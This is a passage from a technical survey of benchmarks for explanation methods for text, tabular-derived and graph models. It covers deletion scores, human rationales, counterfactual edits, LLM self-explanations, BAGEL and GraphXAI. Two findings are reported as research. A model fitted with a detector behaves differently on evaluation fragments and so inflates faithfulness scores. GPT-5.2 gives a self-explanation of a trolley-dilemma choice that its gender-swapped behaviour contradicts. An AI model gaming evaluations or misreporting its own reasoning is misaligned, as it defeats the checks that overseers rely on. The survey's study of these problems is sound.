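$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\big]$$

The five cut-offs in B are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Here $r_k$ contains the words up to the k-th cut-off, and k = 0 stands for the unaltered text. Sufficiency is averaged in the same way.

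In a ten-word sentence, only the last three cut-offs contain at least one word, so the other three terms of the sum are zero. Suppose the method ranks "superb" first, then "acting", "thin", "truly" and the second "is". Deleting one, two and five words might give probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.50. The falls of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.40 add up to 1.35, and dividing by six gives an average fall of 0.225. The probability rises from 0.30 to 0.50 because deleting five words also removes "thin", the main complaint.

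"Thin" ranks third here because its attribution, though negative, is large in absolute value. If the ranking took signs into account, "thin" would come last and remain after all three deletions. The same attributions might then give a final probability of 0.15 and an average fall of 0.28.

The scores for agreement with human rationales don't use the model. Suppose an explanation selects "acting" and "superb", and an annotator marked "acting is truly superb". Both selected words were marked, so precision is 1, but they are only two of the four marked words, so recall is 0.5. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.67. A stricter score, IOU F1, counts a selected span only if its overlap with a marked span is more than half of the text the two cover together. "Acting" and "superb" each cover a quarter of the marked span, so this score is 0.

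For graded scores, ERASER goes down the ranking, recalculates precision and recall after each word, and takes the area under the resulting precision-recall curve (AUPRC). In the example, the marked words rank first, second, fourth and fifth, which gives an AUPRC of just under 0.9.

### LIME, gradients and attention

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME and plain gradients with attention weights, which are the weights a network uses to combine information from different words. These are the results for two of the datasets, with comprehensiveness and sufficiency averaged over the cut-offs:

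| Method | Movies: AUPRC | Movies: compr. | Movies: suff. | CoS-E: AUPRC | CoS-E: compr. | CoS-E: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.217 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.226 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.224 |

LIME has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all five datasets with shorter texts. This is partly expected, because LIME sets its weights by deleting words and recording the output, and the benchmark tests them the same way. On CoS-E, LIME's ranking agrees with people less than a random ranking does, even though deleting its top words has three times the effect.

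AUPRC values cannot be compared across datasets, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of words that people marked. Random rankings score 0.014 on Evidence Inference but reach 0.594 on CoS-E, where the texts are short.

Attention gets an AUPRC of 0.506 on Evidence Inference and 0.525 on BoolQ, far above every other method, and DeYoung and colleagues take its AUPRC results as a sign of better agreement with people. These two values may be an artefact of tied scores. If a method gives every word the same score, joining the points of the curve with a straight line gives an area of (1 + p)/2, where p is the share of words that people marked. That area would be 0.507 on Evidence Inference and 0.537 on BoolQ. Attention weights spread over thousands of words could easily produce many ties. Deleting the words that attention ranked highest also had almost no effect on the model's output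 on these datasets.

### How to raise the scores without better explanations

No reviewer would write "The plot is thin but the is truly". If the model becomes less confident, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken grammar. The random baseline only partly controls for this, because the damage depends on which words are missing. Deleting "truly" leaves normal English, but deleting "acting" leaves "the is".

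In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how far this weakness can be exploited. They trained a second network to recognise whether a text was a normal document, a rationale on its own or a document with its rationale removed. They put this detector in front of the original model, which still handled the normal documents. The system reported a probability of 1 for the predicted class when given a rationale on its own, and 0 when given a document without its rationale.

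Predictions and explanations for normal documents stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose sharply:

| Method | Movies: before | Movies: after | BoolQ: before | BoolQ: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The average gain was 0.59 on Movie Reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ. The rows for random words are identical for both datasets, including the sufficiency scores, so one may be a copying error, but the other rows show the same effect. On both datasets, random words scored higher with the detector than any method did without it.

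Sufficiency improved less, by 0.05 and 0.20, because the model was already confident when it saw only the rationale. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. With that sign, the sum of the two scores is

$$m(r)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

which cannot exceed 1. The average sum rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on Movie Reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ. The formula also shows why the scores can pull against each other: a model that is more confident about the full text has more room to gain on comprehensiveness and less on sufficiency.

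Hsia and colleagues conclude that these metrics "are not suitable to function as benchmarks". Their conclusion is convincing when competitors submit their own models along with their explanations, since a high score may then come from the model's behaviour on fragments that no user will ever enter. It is less convincing for benchmarks that fix the model, such as OpenXAI, because competitors can change only the explanation method and so cannot add a detector. A fixed model may still react to odd fragments in ways that favour one method, but the experiment does not measure how often.

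One proposed fix, EVAL-X, replaces the explained model with a separate evaluator trained on texts with random words hidden. It is meant to detect rationales that merely encode the answer, such as a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues passed this test with rationales that could not show how the model had reached its answer, because their method used nothing from the model except that answer. They chose the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted class in the training data. With ten such words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, close to the original model's 92.5% on full reviews.

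### People mark different words

Human annotations avoid the problem of broken sentences, but they show how people justify an answer, which may differ from how a model reaches it. In e-SNLI, for example, when the first sentence neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could mark words only in the second. A model has to compare the two sentences to reach that answer, so an accurate explanation may well include words from the first, which the benchmark would count as mistakes.

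People also disagree with one another about which words to mark. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied two datasets of offensive posts. In the English one, HateXplain, three people labelled each of about 20,000 posts, and their agreement on the words was only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The usual majority vote drops any word that only one of the three chose. Muscato and colleagues also tested graded marks, which keep those words.

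They also use graded versions of the deletion scores, which disturb each word in proportion to its importance instead of deleting it. The removal method matters for text as well as for tables. On the Portuguese dataset, switching to the graded version reversed the order of two models whose attention weights served as explanations. Their comprehensiveness was 0.454 and 0.218 with full deletion, but 0.430 and 0.606 with the graded version.

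### Changing a concept instead of deleting a word

Rewriting the text is a more natural test. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. Each aspect can be positive, negative or unmentioned. The dataset has 15,089 readable texts. Five people checked each text, and 99% of the edits changed the aspect's label as intended.

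For a model f and a review x, the effect of changing a concept from c to c′ is

$$f(x_{c'}) - f(x_c)$$

An explanation method must estimate this effect without seeing the edited review. Its error is the distance between the estimated and measured effects, averaged over many pairs of reviews. Suppose a model predicts 3.9 stars for "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and 2.1 stars when the review is edited to call the lobster terrible. The effect is −1.8 stars, so an estimate of −1.0 is off by 0.8 for this pair. CEBaB makes the same comparison using the model's scores for all five ratings instead of one number.

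Word attributions do not fit this standard directly. "Excellent" describes both the lobster and the decor, so its attribution mixes two concepts. The review also doesn't mention noise, so word attributions cannot show how much a complaint about noise would lower the rating, which CEBaB can measure by adding such a complaint.

Changing a restaurant's service from bad to good adds an average of 0.98 stars to people's ratings and 1.42 stars to the predictions of a fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language network. A faithful explanation should give 1.42, because the standard is the model's behaviour rather than diners' opinions.

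Abraham and colleagues tested six concept-based methods against a simple baseline. The baseline takes a real review with the same aspect labels as the edited one and compares the model's outputs for the two. It did best overall, and only two methods matched it on any of three distance measures. But the comparison was uneven, because the baseline was given the change to estimate and predicted labels for all four aspects, while several of the methods had neither piece of information.

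Editing texts by hand is slow and expensive. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier project in which each edited text took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. At those rates, CEBaB's edits would take over 900 hours and cost about $10,000.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the texts instead. They specify how concepts affect one another, for example how a job applicant's gender affects education and work experience. When they change one concept, they update the others that depend on it, and GPT-4o writes a new text with the same structure and fictional author. The three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, descriptions of symptoms, and applicants' personal statements. The texts average more than 300 words.

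The best method finds a similar real example that has the changed concept, using a network trained on the same task to judge similarity. Its average error is 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and it orders the effects of two changes correctly 74% of the time. Asking a language model to write the changed text worked better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy, where its error was 0.55. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating the human edits that CEBaB treats as correct. The two benchmarks also measure different effects, since CEBaB holds the other concepts fixed while LIBERTy lets them change.

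### EvalxNLP and the move away from full deletion

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) offer a more recent toolkit for word attributions, *EvalxNLP*. They argue that general toolkits such as OpenXAI, BEExAI and Quantus lack metrics designed for text, and that XAI-Bench's synthetic data may not represent real language. They also describe OpenXAI and BEExAI as supporting several data types, but both cover only tabular data. The correction strengthens their argument, since neither toolkit has human rationales or a rule for removing a word.

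EvalxNLP includes eight explanation methods: plain gradients, Gradient x Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Guided Backpropagation (which keeps only positive gradients), LIME, SHAP and a version of SHAP that accounts for interactions between words. It covers the Movie Reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI datasets. It uses ERASER's three scores for agreement with human rationales, and two other scores for how concentrated the attribution is.

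EvalxNLP replaces ERASER's two faithfulness scores with soft versions because Dhaini and colleagues consider full deletion inaccurate. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the soft versions randomly set some of these to zero. How many depends on the word's importance. The sentence keeps its length and word order, but the network still receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. EvalxNLP's other two faithfulness metrics drop or mask the top-ranked words completely, so they still have the original problem.

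In a trial on Movie Reviews, DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, SHAP's attributions best matched human rationales, and Integrated Gradients gave the most concentrated attributions. Twenty people tried the toolkit and rated it above 3 out of 5 on every criterion. Those with less experience in natural language processing gave higher ratings on most questions, and only 11 participants had used a comparable tool. The ratings measure ease of use and satisfaction, not whether the explanations are correct.

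### Explanations that a language model writes itself

Deletion scores can still be used with large language models if the response is fixed. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports comprehensiveness and sufficiency for six models on seven prompts, measuring how the input words affect one response. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) introduces a dataset for testing word attributions in generated text. But the same prompt can produce many responses, and each may need a different explanation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls evaluation for open-ended text "inherently ill-posed" because there is no correct answer to compare with.

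Language models can also explain their answers in their own sentences. No separate method produces these explanations, so they are not strictly post hoc, but people use them for the same purpose. For the film review, a model might write, "The praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot." This sentence does not score or select words from the review, and "praise", "outweighs" and "complaint" do not appear there. Deleting everything the sentence refers to would remove the evidence on both sides, so the prediction might hardly change even if the explanation were right. Counting the words it shares with a person's explanation would penalise a good paraphrase.

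Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give further reasons why deletion tests work poorly for these explanations in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A language model may answer differently when someone runs the same prompt twice or removes a comma. It may also keep predicting that a review is positive after every word of praise has been deleted. They accept that this last result can count against an explanation that named those words as the cause.

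One solution is to ask the model for an explanation in a form that existing tests can score. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to decide whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera, to score each word or field, and to propose a change that would reverse the decision. Across ten datasets, these explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Post hoc methods did better but needed many more calls to the model. Using the model's own scores to guide a post hoc search gave similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation.

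Free-text explanations need a different test. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) has the model rewrite its explanation to support another answer, then answer the question again with the new explanation in context. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. However, a model that follows any explanation in its context would pass, whether or not its original explanation was faithful.

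Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) use this test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* to compare attributions with explanations written by the models themselves. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to a second question on the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions when the explanation was included.

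| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-written, after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Self-written reasoning, before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The test scores different families of explanation on one scale, which measures how useful they are to a reader. A single word may be the true cause of an answer and still not help GPT-5-mini predict it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so much of the gain probably came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

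Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, keep the second question closer to the first. They turned tables such as patient records into short descriptions and chose pairs of real cases that differed in at most two features, which also avoids broken sentences. If A is the accuracy of the predictions, their score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

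An explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 86% would score 0.3, because it corrected 30% of the errors. Across 18 language models, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have some knowledge of their own behaviour.

They also found that 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

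## Graph explanations: BAGEL and its four tests

Some models take a network as input instead of a text or a row of a table. In Cora, one of the datasets in BAGEL, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words it contains. A graph neural network can predict a paper's subject from all of this. At each layer, it combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours and transforms the result:

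$$x_v^{(\ell)} = \text{TRANSFORM}\Big(\text{AGG}\big(\{x_u^{(\ell-1)} : u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $x_v^{(\ell)}$ is the list of numbers for node v after layer ℓ, and N(v) is the set of its neighbours. After one layer, a paper's numbers depend on the papers directly linked to it, and after two layers they also depend on those papers' neighbours. The prediction may depend on a word in the paper, the contents of a cited paper, or the citation that links the two, so an explanation may select features, nodes or edges.

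Rathee and colleagues ran nine explanation methods on four graph networks, which differ mainly in how they combine neighbours. GCN weights neighbours by their number of links, GAT learns the weights, GIN adds the neighbours up, and APPNP passes predictions along the edges. Six of the nine methods use gradients or the network's last layer. The other three were designed for graphs:

- GNNExplainer learns soft masks for edges and features, adjusting them so that the masked graph still gives the original prediction.
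- PGM-Explainer alters the features of nearby nodes at random, fits a small probabilistic model to the results, and returns a hard mask of nodes.
- Zorro builds hard masks by adding one node or feature at a time.

### Randomising everything outside the explanation

RDT-Fidelity measures how often the prediction stays the same when random values replace everything outside the explanation. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *Zorro*, proposed it and named it after rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a message and still reconstruct it approximately. If X holds the original features, M(S) is the mask for explanation S, and Z holds random values, the altered input and the score are

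$$Y_S = X \odot M(S) + Z \odot (1 - M(S)), \qquad \mathcal{F}(S) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(Y_S) = f(X)\}\big]$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Rathee and colleagues draw Z from the features' values across the dataset. They leave all the edges in place, so the score does not test whether an explanation includes the right edges.

Random replacement values keep an explanation from passing merely because the baseline is convenient. Suppose a network approves a loan if the numbers attached to four linked accounts add up to zero or more, and those numbers are 3, 1, 0 and −2. If zeros replaced everything outside the explanation, an explanation that named no accounts would pass, because four zeros add up to zero. Funke and colleagues use a similar example to argue against fixed baselines. If the replacements are instead whole numbers from −2 to 3, all equally likely, the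 scores are as follows.

| Accounts in the explanation | RDT-Fidelity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| The account with −2 | 0.50 |
| The account with 1 | 0.84 |
| The account with 3 | 0.95 |
| The accounts with 3 and 1 | 1.00 |

The accounts with 3 and 1 guarantee approval whatever the other two contain. Naming the account with −2 lowers the score because that account counted against approval, even though it affected the sum. RDT-Fidelity therefore gives higher scores to explanations that list only the evidence for a prediction.

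The first row shows why a score needs a baseline. On Cora with GCN, an empty explanation scores 0.15, about what guessing among seven subjects would give. Zorro scores 0.97, PGM-Explainer 0.84 and GNNExplainer 0.71. The plain gradient scores 0.15, the same as the empty explanation.

Zorro's lead is expected because at each step it adds the node or feature that raises RDT-Fidelity the most, and in BAGEL it stops at a threshold of 0.98. Its scores of 0.96 or 0.97 on every combination of network and citation dataset mainly show that the search reached its target. The same four people developed Zorro, RDT-Fidelity and BAGEL. That doesn't make the test wrong, but evidence that Zorro's explanations are good has to come from tests it does not optimise.

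The gradient's low score may come from the scoring formula rather than the explanation. Gradient methods return soft masks, in which an importance of 0.01 keeps 1% of a feature's value and adds 99% of a random one. A method that gives every feature a small importance therefore scores nearly the same as an empty explanation, even if it ranks the features well. Multiplying the importances by a constant would change the score without changing the ranking.

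The published results fit this suspicion. Gradient x Input scores the same as the empty explanation, to two decimals, in all 12 combinations of network and citation dataset. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, the six methods based on gradients or the last layer all score 0.38 or 0.39 with GCN. Six different rankings would be unlikely to produce such similar scores if the ranking mattered much.

In MUTAG and PROTEINS, the network classifies a whole graph instead of one node. Zorro, the method with the highest RDT-Fidelity, does not cover this task, so it is missing from half of the comparison. On PROTEINS, PGM-Explainer still scores at least 0.89, but the gradient methods overtake GNNExplainer with three of the four networks. The gradient methods score about 0.9 or more with every network, while GNNExplainer scores 0.38 with GCN and 0.23 with GIN. Rathee and colleagues report no empty baseline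 for these datasets, so the high scores may only mean that the networks give the same answer for most random inputs.

Rathee and colleagues also say that high RDT-Fidelity implies high stability. They don't mean stability under small changes to the input, which OpenXAI measures. Funke and colleagues define the stability of an explanation as

$$\gamma(S) = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{Y})}$$

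where $\mathcal{Y}$ is 1 if the prediction survives a random replacement and 0 if it does not. The variance of such a quantity is at most 0.25, so this score always lies between 0.8 and 1. An explanation that never preserves the prediction scores a perfect 1, as Funke and colleagues point out, which is why they prefer RDT-Fidelity.

### Entropy as a measure of size

An explanation that includes the whole input has an RDT-Fidelity of 1 and is useless. BAGEL therefore also measures how widely an explanation spreads its importance. After rescaling the mask values so that they add up to 1, Rathee and colleagues compute the entropy

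$$H(p) = -\sum_{\phi \in M} p(\phi) \log p(\phi)$$

over the set M of nodes or features. A hard mask that selects k nodes has an entropy of log k, so the explanation "the accounts with 3 and 1" scores log 2, or 0.69, and naming all four accounts scores 1.39. The formula also works for soft masks without a cut-off, which a plain count of selected nodes would need.

On Cora with APPNP, Zorro's explanations have an entropy of 1.48, PGM-Explainer's 1.99, and the soft-mask methods' between 2.31 and 2.51. If these entropies use natural logarithms, Zorro's explanations are about as concentrated as an even split over four nodes, PGM-Explainer's over seven, and the others over 10 to 12.

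The entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of nodes in the neighbourhood, so datasets with small neighbourhoods tend to have low scores whatever the explanation method. Funke and colleagues therefore use entropy to compare explanations of the same input. Entropy is also calculated without using the model, so an explanation that names one node at random scores zero, the best possible score.

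### Ten added edges for each misclassified node

BAGEL's correctness test measures whether explanations find edges that were deliberately added to the graph. Faber and colleagues had objected that a trained model may ignore a planted answer, so the test uses only cases where the prediction changed after the edges were added. For example, GCN misclassifies 88 papers in Cora. Rathee and colleagues link each of them to ten training papers with the same true label and retrain the network, which then classifies 79 of the 88 correctly. They explain only these 79 predictions and compute the explanations' precision and recall in identifying the ten added neighbours.

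A soft mask scores every node, so Rathee and colleagues keep only the 20 highest-scoring nodes. The table compares the results for a GCN on Cora with the RDT-Fidelity scores for the same network.

| Method | RDT-Fidelity | Nodes selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 0.97 | 45 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.84 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.71 | 20 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
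| Integrated Gradients | 0.45 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.44 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Plain gradient | 0.15 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.15 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

GNNExplainer now leads clearly. The plain gradient is level with Zorro, although it did no better than an empty explanation on RDT-Fidelity. GNNExplainer also leads on CiteSeer, another citation dataset, with an F1 of at least 0.61 for every network. With 20 nodes and ten correct answers, the highest possible F1 is 0.67.

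Much of Zorro's deficit comes from its long explanations. It finds eight of the ten added neighbours on average, almost as many as GNNExplainer, but its own stopping rule produces a list of 45 nodes. Rathee and colleagues also tried a different cut-off for the soft masks, keeping every node with above-average importance. GNNExplainer's list then grows to 108 nodes and its precision falls to 0.11, which gives an F1 of about 0.20, compared with Zorro's 0.30. Which of the two methods ranks higher therefore depends on the cut-off used for the soft mask.

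The benchmark doesn't compare these scores with a simple baseline. All ten added nodes are direct neighbours of the paper in question, and a paper in Cora has only three or four links on average. A rule that listed direct neighbours first, without using the model, would therefore find nearly all ten within its first 20 nodes and beat GNNExplainer. A random choice of 20 nodes from a neighbourhood of about 108 would find two on average, and PGM-Explainer hardly improves on that.

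The change in prediction is better evidence than a planted label alone, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the added edges. Retraining can change a prediction for other reasons, and Rathee and colleagues do not report how many nodes would have become correct without any new edges. Even if the edges caused the change, the network may need only some of them. If three edges were enough, an explanation that named only those three would have a recall of 0.3.

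The number of cases also varies. GIN misclassified only six papers in Cora, and it classified all six correctly after retraining. GNNExplainer, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients each found every added neighbour in these six cases. The neighbourhoods had about 39 nodes, so 20 nodes picked at random would have included about five of the ten added neighbours. Comparing methods on GIN requires the 56 cases from CiteSeer, where GNNExplainer has an F1 of 0.63 and Integrated Gradients 0.49.

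### Film reviews as graphs

People can't easily mark the important citations in a network of papers, so Rathee and colleagues used the Movie Reviews dataset from ERASER, in which annotators had marked the words that support each review's verdict. They removed common words such as "the", made each remaining word a node, and linked any two words that were at most two positions apart. The sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb" becomes the nodes "plot", "thin", "acting", "truly" and "superb", with an edge between "thin" and "acting" even though "thin" describes the plot. The average review has about 500 nodes.

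Each node's features come from GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, so randomising them one by one makes little sense. Rathee and colleagues therefore use ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness here, deleting whole nodes, each of which is a word. They divide the sum over the five cut-offs by five, whereas ERASER divides by six, so the same changes in confidence give scores 20% higher in BAGEL.

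The table shows the results for GCN. AUPRC and F1 measure agreement with the annotators, and F1 uses the mean importance as its threshold.

| Method | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | AUPRC | F1 | Words selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 168 |
| Plain gradient | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 265 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 221 |
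| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 225 |
| CAM | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 224 |
| GradCAM | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 175 |

GNNExplainer, which was best at finding the added edges, has the worst sufficiency. Keeping only its top words lowers the model's confidence by 0.56 on average, while deleting them changes almost nothing. The plain gradient is best or tied for best on both measures. Rathee and colleagues suggest that GNNExplainer does poorly because it learns its masks for structure and features together, while the test uses only the structure mask and keeps every feature. They also had to convert its edge scores into node scores by dividing each edge's importance between the two words it joins. Its weakness also depends on the network. With GIN, its sufficiency is 0.24, close to all the others, and its comprehensiveness of 0.32 is nearly the highest.

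CAM, which scores nodes by their representation in the last layer, has the highest F1 for agreement with people, but deleting its top words hardly affects the prediction. A method that highlights emotive words whether or not the network uses them would probably produce this pattern, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm that CAM does this.

The agreement scores should also be compared with chance levels, which BAGEL does not report. The annotators marked an average of 165 words per review, about a third of the nodes, so a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.33. The F1 score averages one score for marked words and another for unmarked words. Selecting 220 words at random would give about 0.49, the same as Integrated Gradients and slightly below the plain gradient. PGM-Explainer selects 25 words and scores 0.42, but selecting none would give about 0.40.

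GradCAM has the best AUPRC and the worst F1, and its AUPRC is 0.67 for all four networks. Tied scores could explain this, as they could for attention in ERASER. If a method gave every word the same importance, its AUPRC could be about 0.66. A cutoff at the mean would then select either all the words, giving an F1 of about 0.25, or none, giving about 0.40. GradCAM's F1 lies between these values. But its good sufficiency scores on the same reviews are hard to reconcile with ties, so the cause remains uncertain.

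The choice of cut-off matters for other methods too. With GIN, GNNExplainer's AUPRC is 0.45, similar to its scores with the other networks, but the cut-off at the mean selects 410 words and its F1 drops to 0.35.

Rathee and colleagues concede that a low score can come from either the model or the explanation method, and that one cannot tell which. GIN, for example, classifies 78% of reviews correctly, compared with 85% for GCN and GAT, but most explanations of GIN agree with people about as well as those of GAT. Either GIN uses the same words as GAT but still makes more errors, or the explanations are too inaccurate to show that it uses different ones.

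### GraphXAI: planted houses and benzene rings

BAGEL relies mainly on real graphs. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) instead introduces GraphXAI, a library built around ShapeGGen, which generates artificial graphs. ShapeGGen makes many copies of a small shape, such as a five-node "house" (a square with a triangle on top), and connects them into one large graph. A node's class depends on how many of the shapes it touches or belongs to. The correct explanation consists of the nodes of the shapes within the network's reach, the edges among them, and the features that ShapeGGen made informative.

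Agarwal and colleagues score an explanation by its overlap with this answer, using the Jaccard index

$$\frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the correct nodes it selects, FP the wrong ones, and FN the correct ones it misses. An explanation with five nodes, three of them in a five-node house, scores 3/7, or 0.43. If several answers are valid, as with a molecule that has two benzene rings, the best match counts. A separate score, unfaithfulness, sets the features outside the explanation to zero and compares the new class probabilities with the old ones:

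$$1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(f(S)\,\|\,f(S'))\big)$$

Here S is the part of the graph that the network receives, S′ is the same part after masking, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Lower values are better. The table gives both scores for a ShapeGGen graph and for molecules that the network classifies by whether they contain a benzene ring. SubgraphX, which BAGEL does not include, searches for the connected group of nodes with the highest Shapley value.

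| Method | Houses: overlap | Houses: unfaithfulness | Benzene: overlap | Benzene: unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| Plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.122 | 0.262 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.291 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.044 | 0.182 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.129 | 0.444 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.371 | 0.513 |

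SubgraphX leads on both scores for the artificial graph, while GNNExplainer overlaps with the planted houses less than a random choice does. Even SubgraphX's overlap score is low, at 0.324. If its explanations had as many nodes as the correct answers, that score would mean that about half of the nodes it selected were right.

On the molecules, the overlap and unfaithfulness scores conflict. SubgraphX finds the benzene ring best but preserves the prediction no better than random nodes do, while Integrated Gradients mostly misses the ring but preserves the prediction best. The network may recognise benzene by something other than the whole ring, which would make the overlap score misleading. Or setting features to zero may produce inputs so strange that the unfaithfulness score is misleading. It isn't possible to tell from these two scores alone which is the case.

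Agarwal and colleagues say that ShapeGGen avoids the problems that Faber and colleagues identified, including redundant answers. But ShapeGGen creates the informative features from each node's label, so a network could predict the label from those features without recognising any houses. Keeping a random quarter of a node's features hardly changed the predictions, which suggests that the network relied little on the informative features.

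A house also contains a square and a triangle. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that, in an earlier benchmark, either shape alone produced the correct prediction about as reliably as the full house. If a ShapeGGen network also relies on the triangle, an explanation that names exactly the triangle's three nodes has an overlap of only 0.6.

Two chemistry benchmarks address other gaps. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) includes molecules for which the correct explanation is empty, so a method that always highlights something gets these wrong. However, its networks are trained, so a low score could still come from the network rather than the explanation method. *WOMBAT* (2026) instead uses 14 hand-built graph networks that detect specified chemical patterns, much as XAI-Units uses hand-built networks for tabular data.

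### When a faithful explanation includes everything

BAGEL and GraphXAI both treat higher faithfulness as better. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) question whether this goal makes sense for graph networks. They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the model's output and every change inside it does. They prove that, for a large class of networks, the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire neighbourhood the network uses as input, or the entire graph if the network classifies graphs.

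The proof concerns injective networks, which give different neighbourhoods different internal representations. Researchers value this property because it lets a network distinguish more graphs, and GIN was designed to have it. Since any change to the neighbourhood changes the representation, leaving out even one node breaks strict faithfulness. The only strictly faithful explanation is therefore the whole neighbourhood, which is the same whatever the network has learned and so gives no information about how the network produces its predictions.

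This result is less damaging to BAGEL than it may seem, because the theorem counts any change in the predicted probabilities, however small, whereas RDT-Fidelity only checks whether the predicted class stays the same. In the account example, all four numbers affect the sum, so a strictly faithful explanation of the sum has to name all four accounts, but two accounts are enough to guarantee approval. Azzolin and colleagues accept that an explanation can give up strict faithfulness to be shorter. The theorem rules out treating perfect faithfulness as the ideal and adding brevity as an afterthought.

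Their other objection applies directly to tests that delete the whole explanation. In a line of nodes, $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n$, the prediction of a one-layer network for $u_1$ depends only on $u_1$ and $u_2$. One explanation consists of the link between $u_1$ and $u_2$, and another consists of every link in the line. Deleting either one cuts $u_1$ off from $u_2$ and has the same effect on the prediction, so the test does not penalise the second explanation for its useless links.

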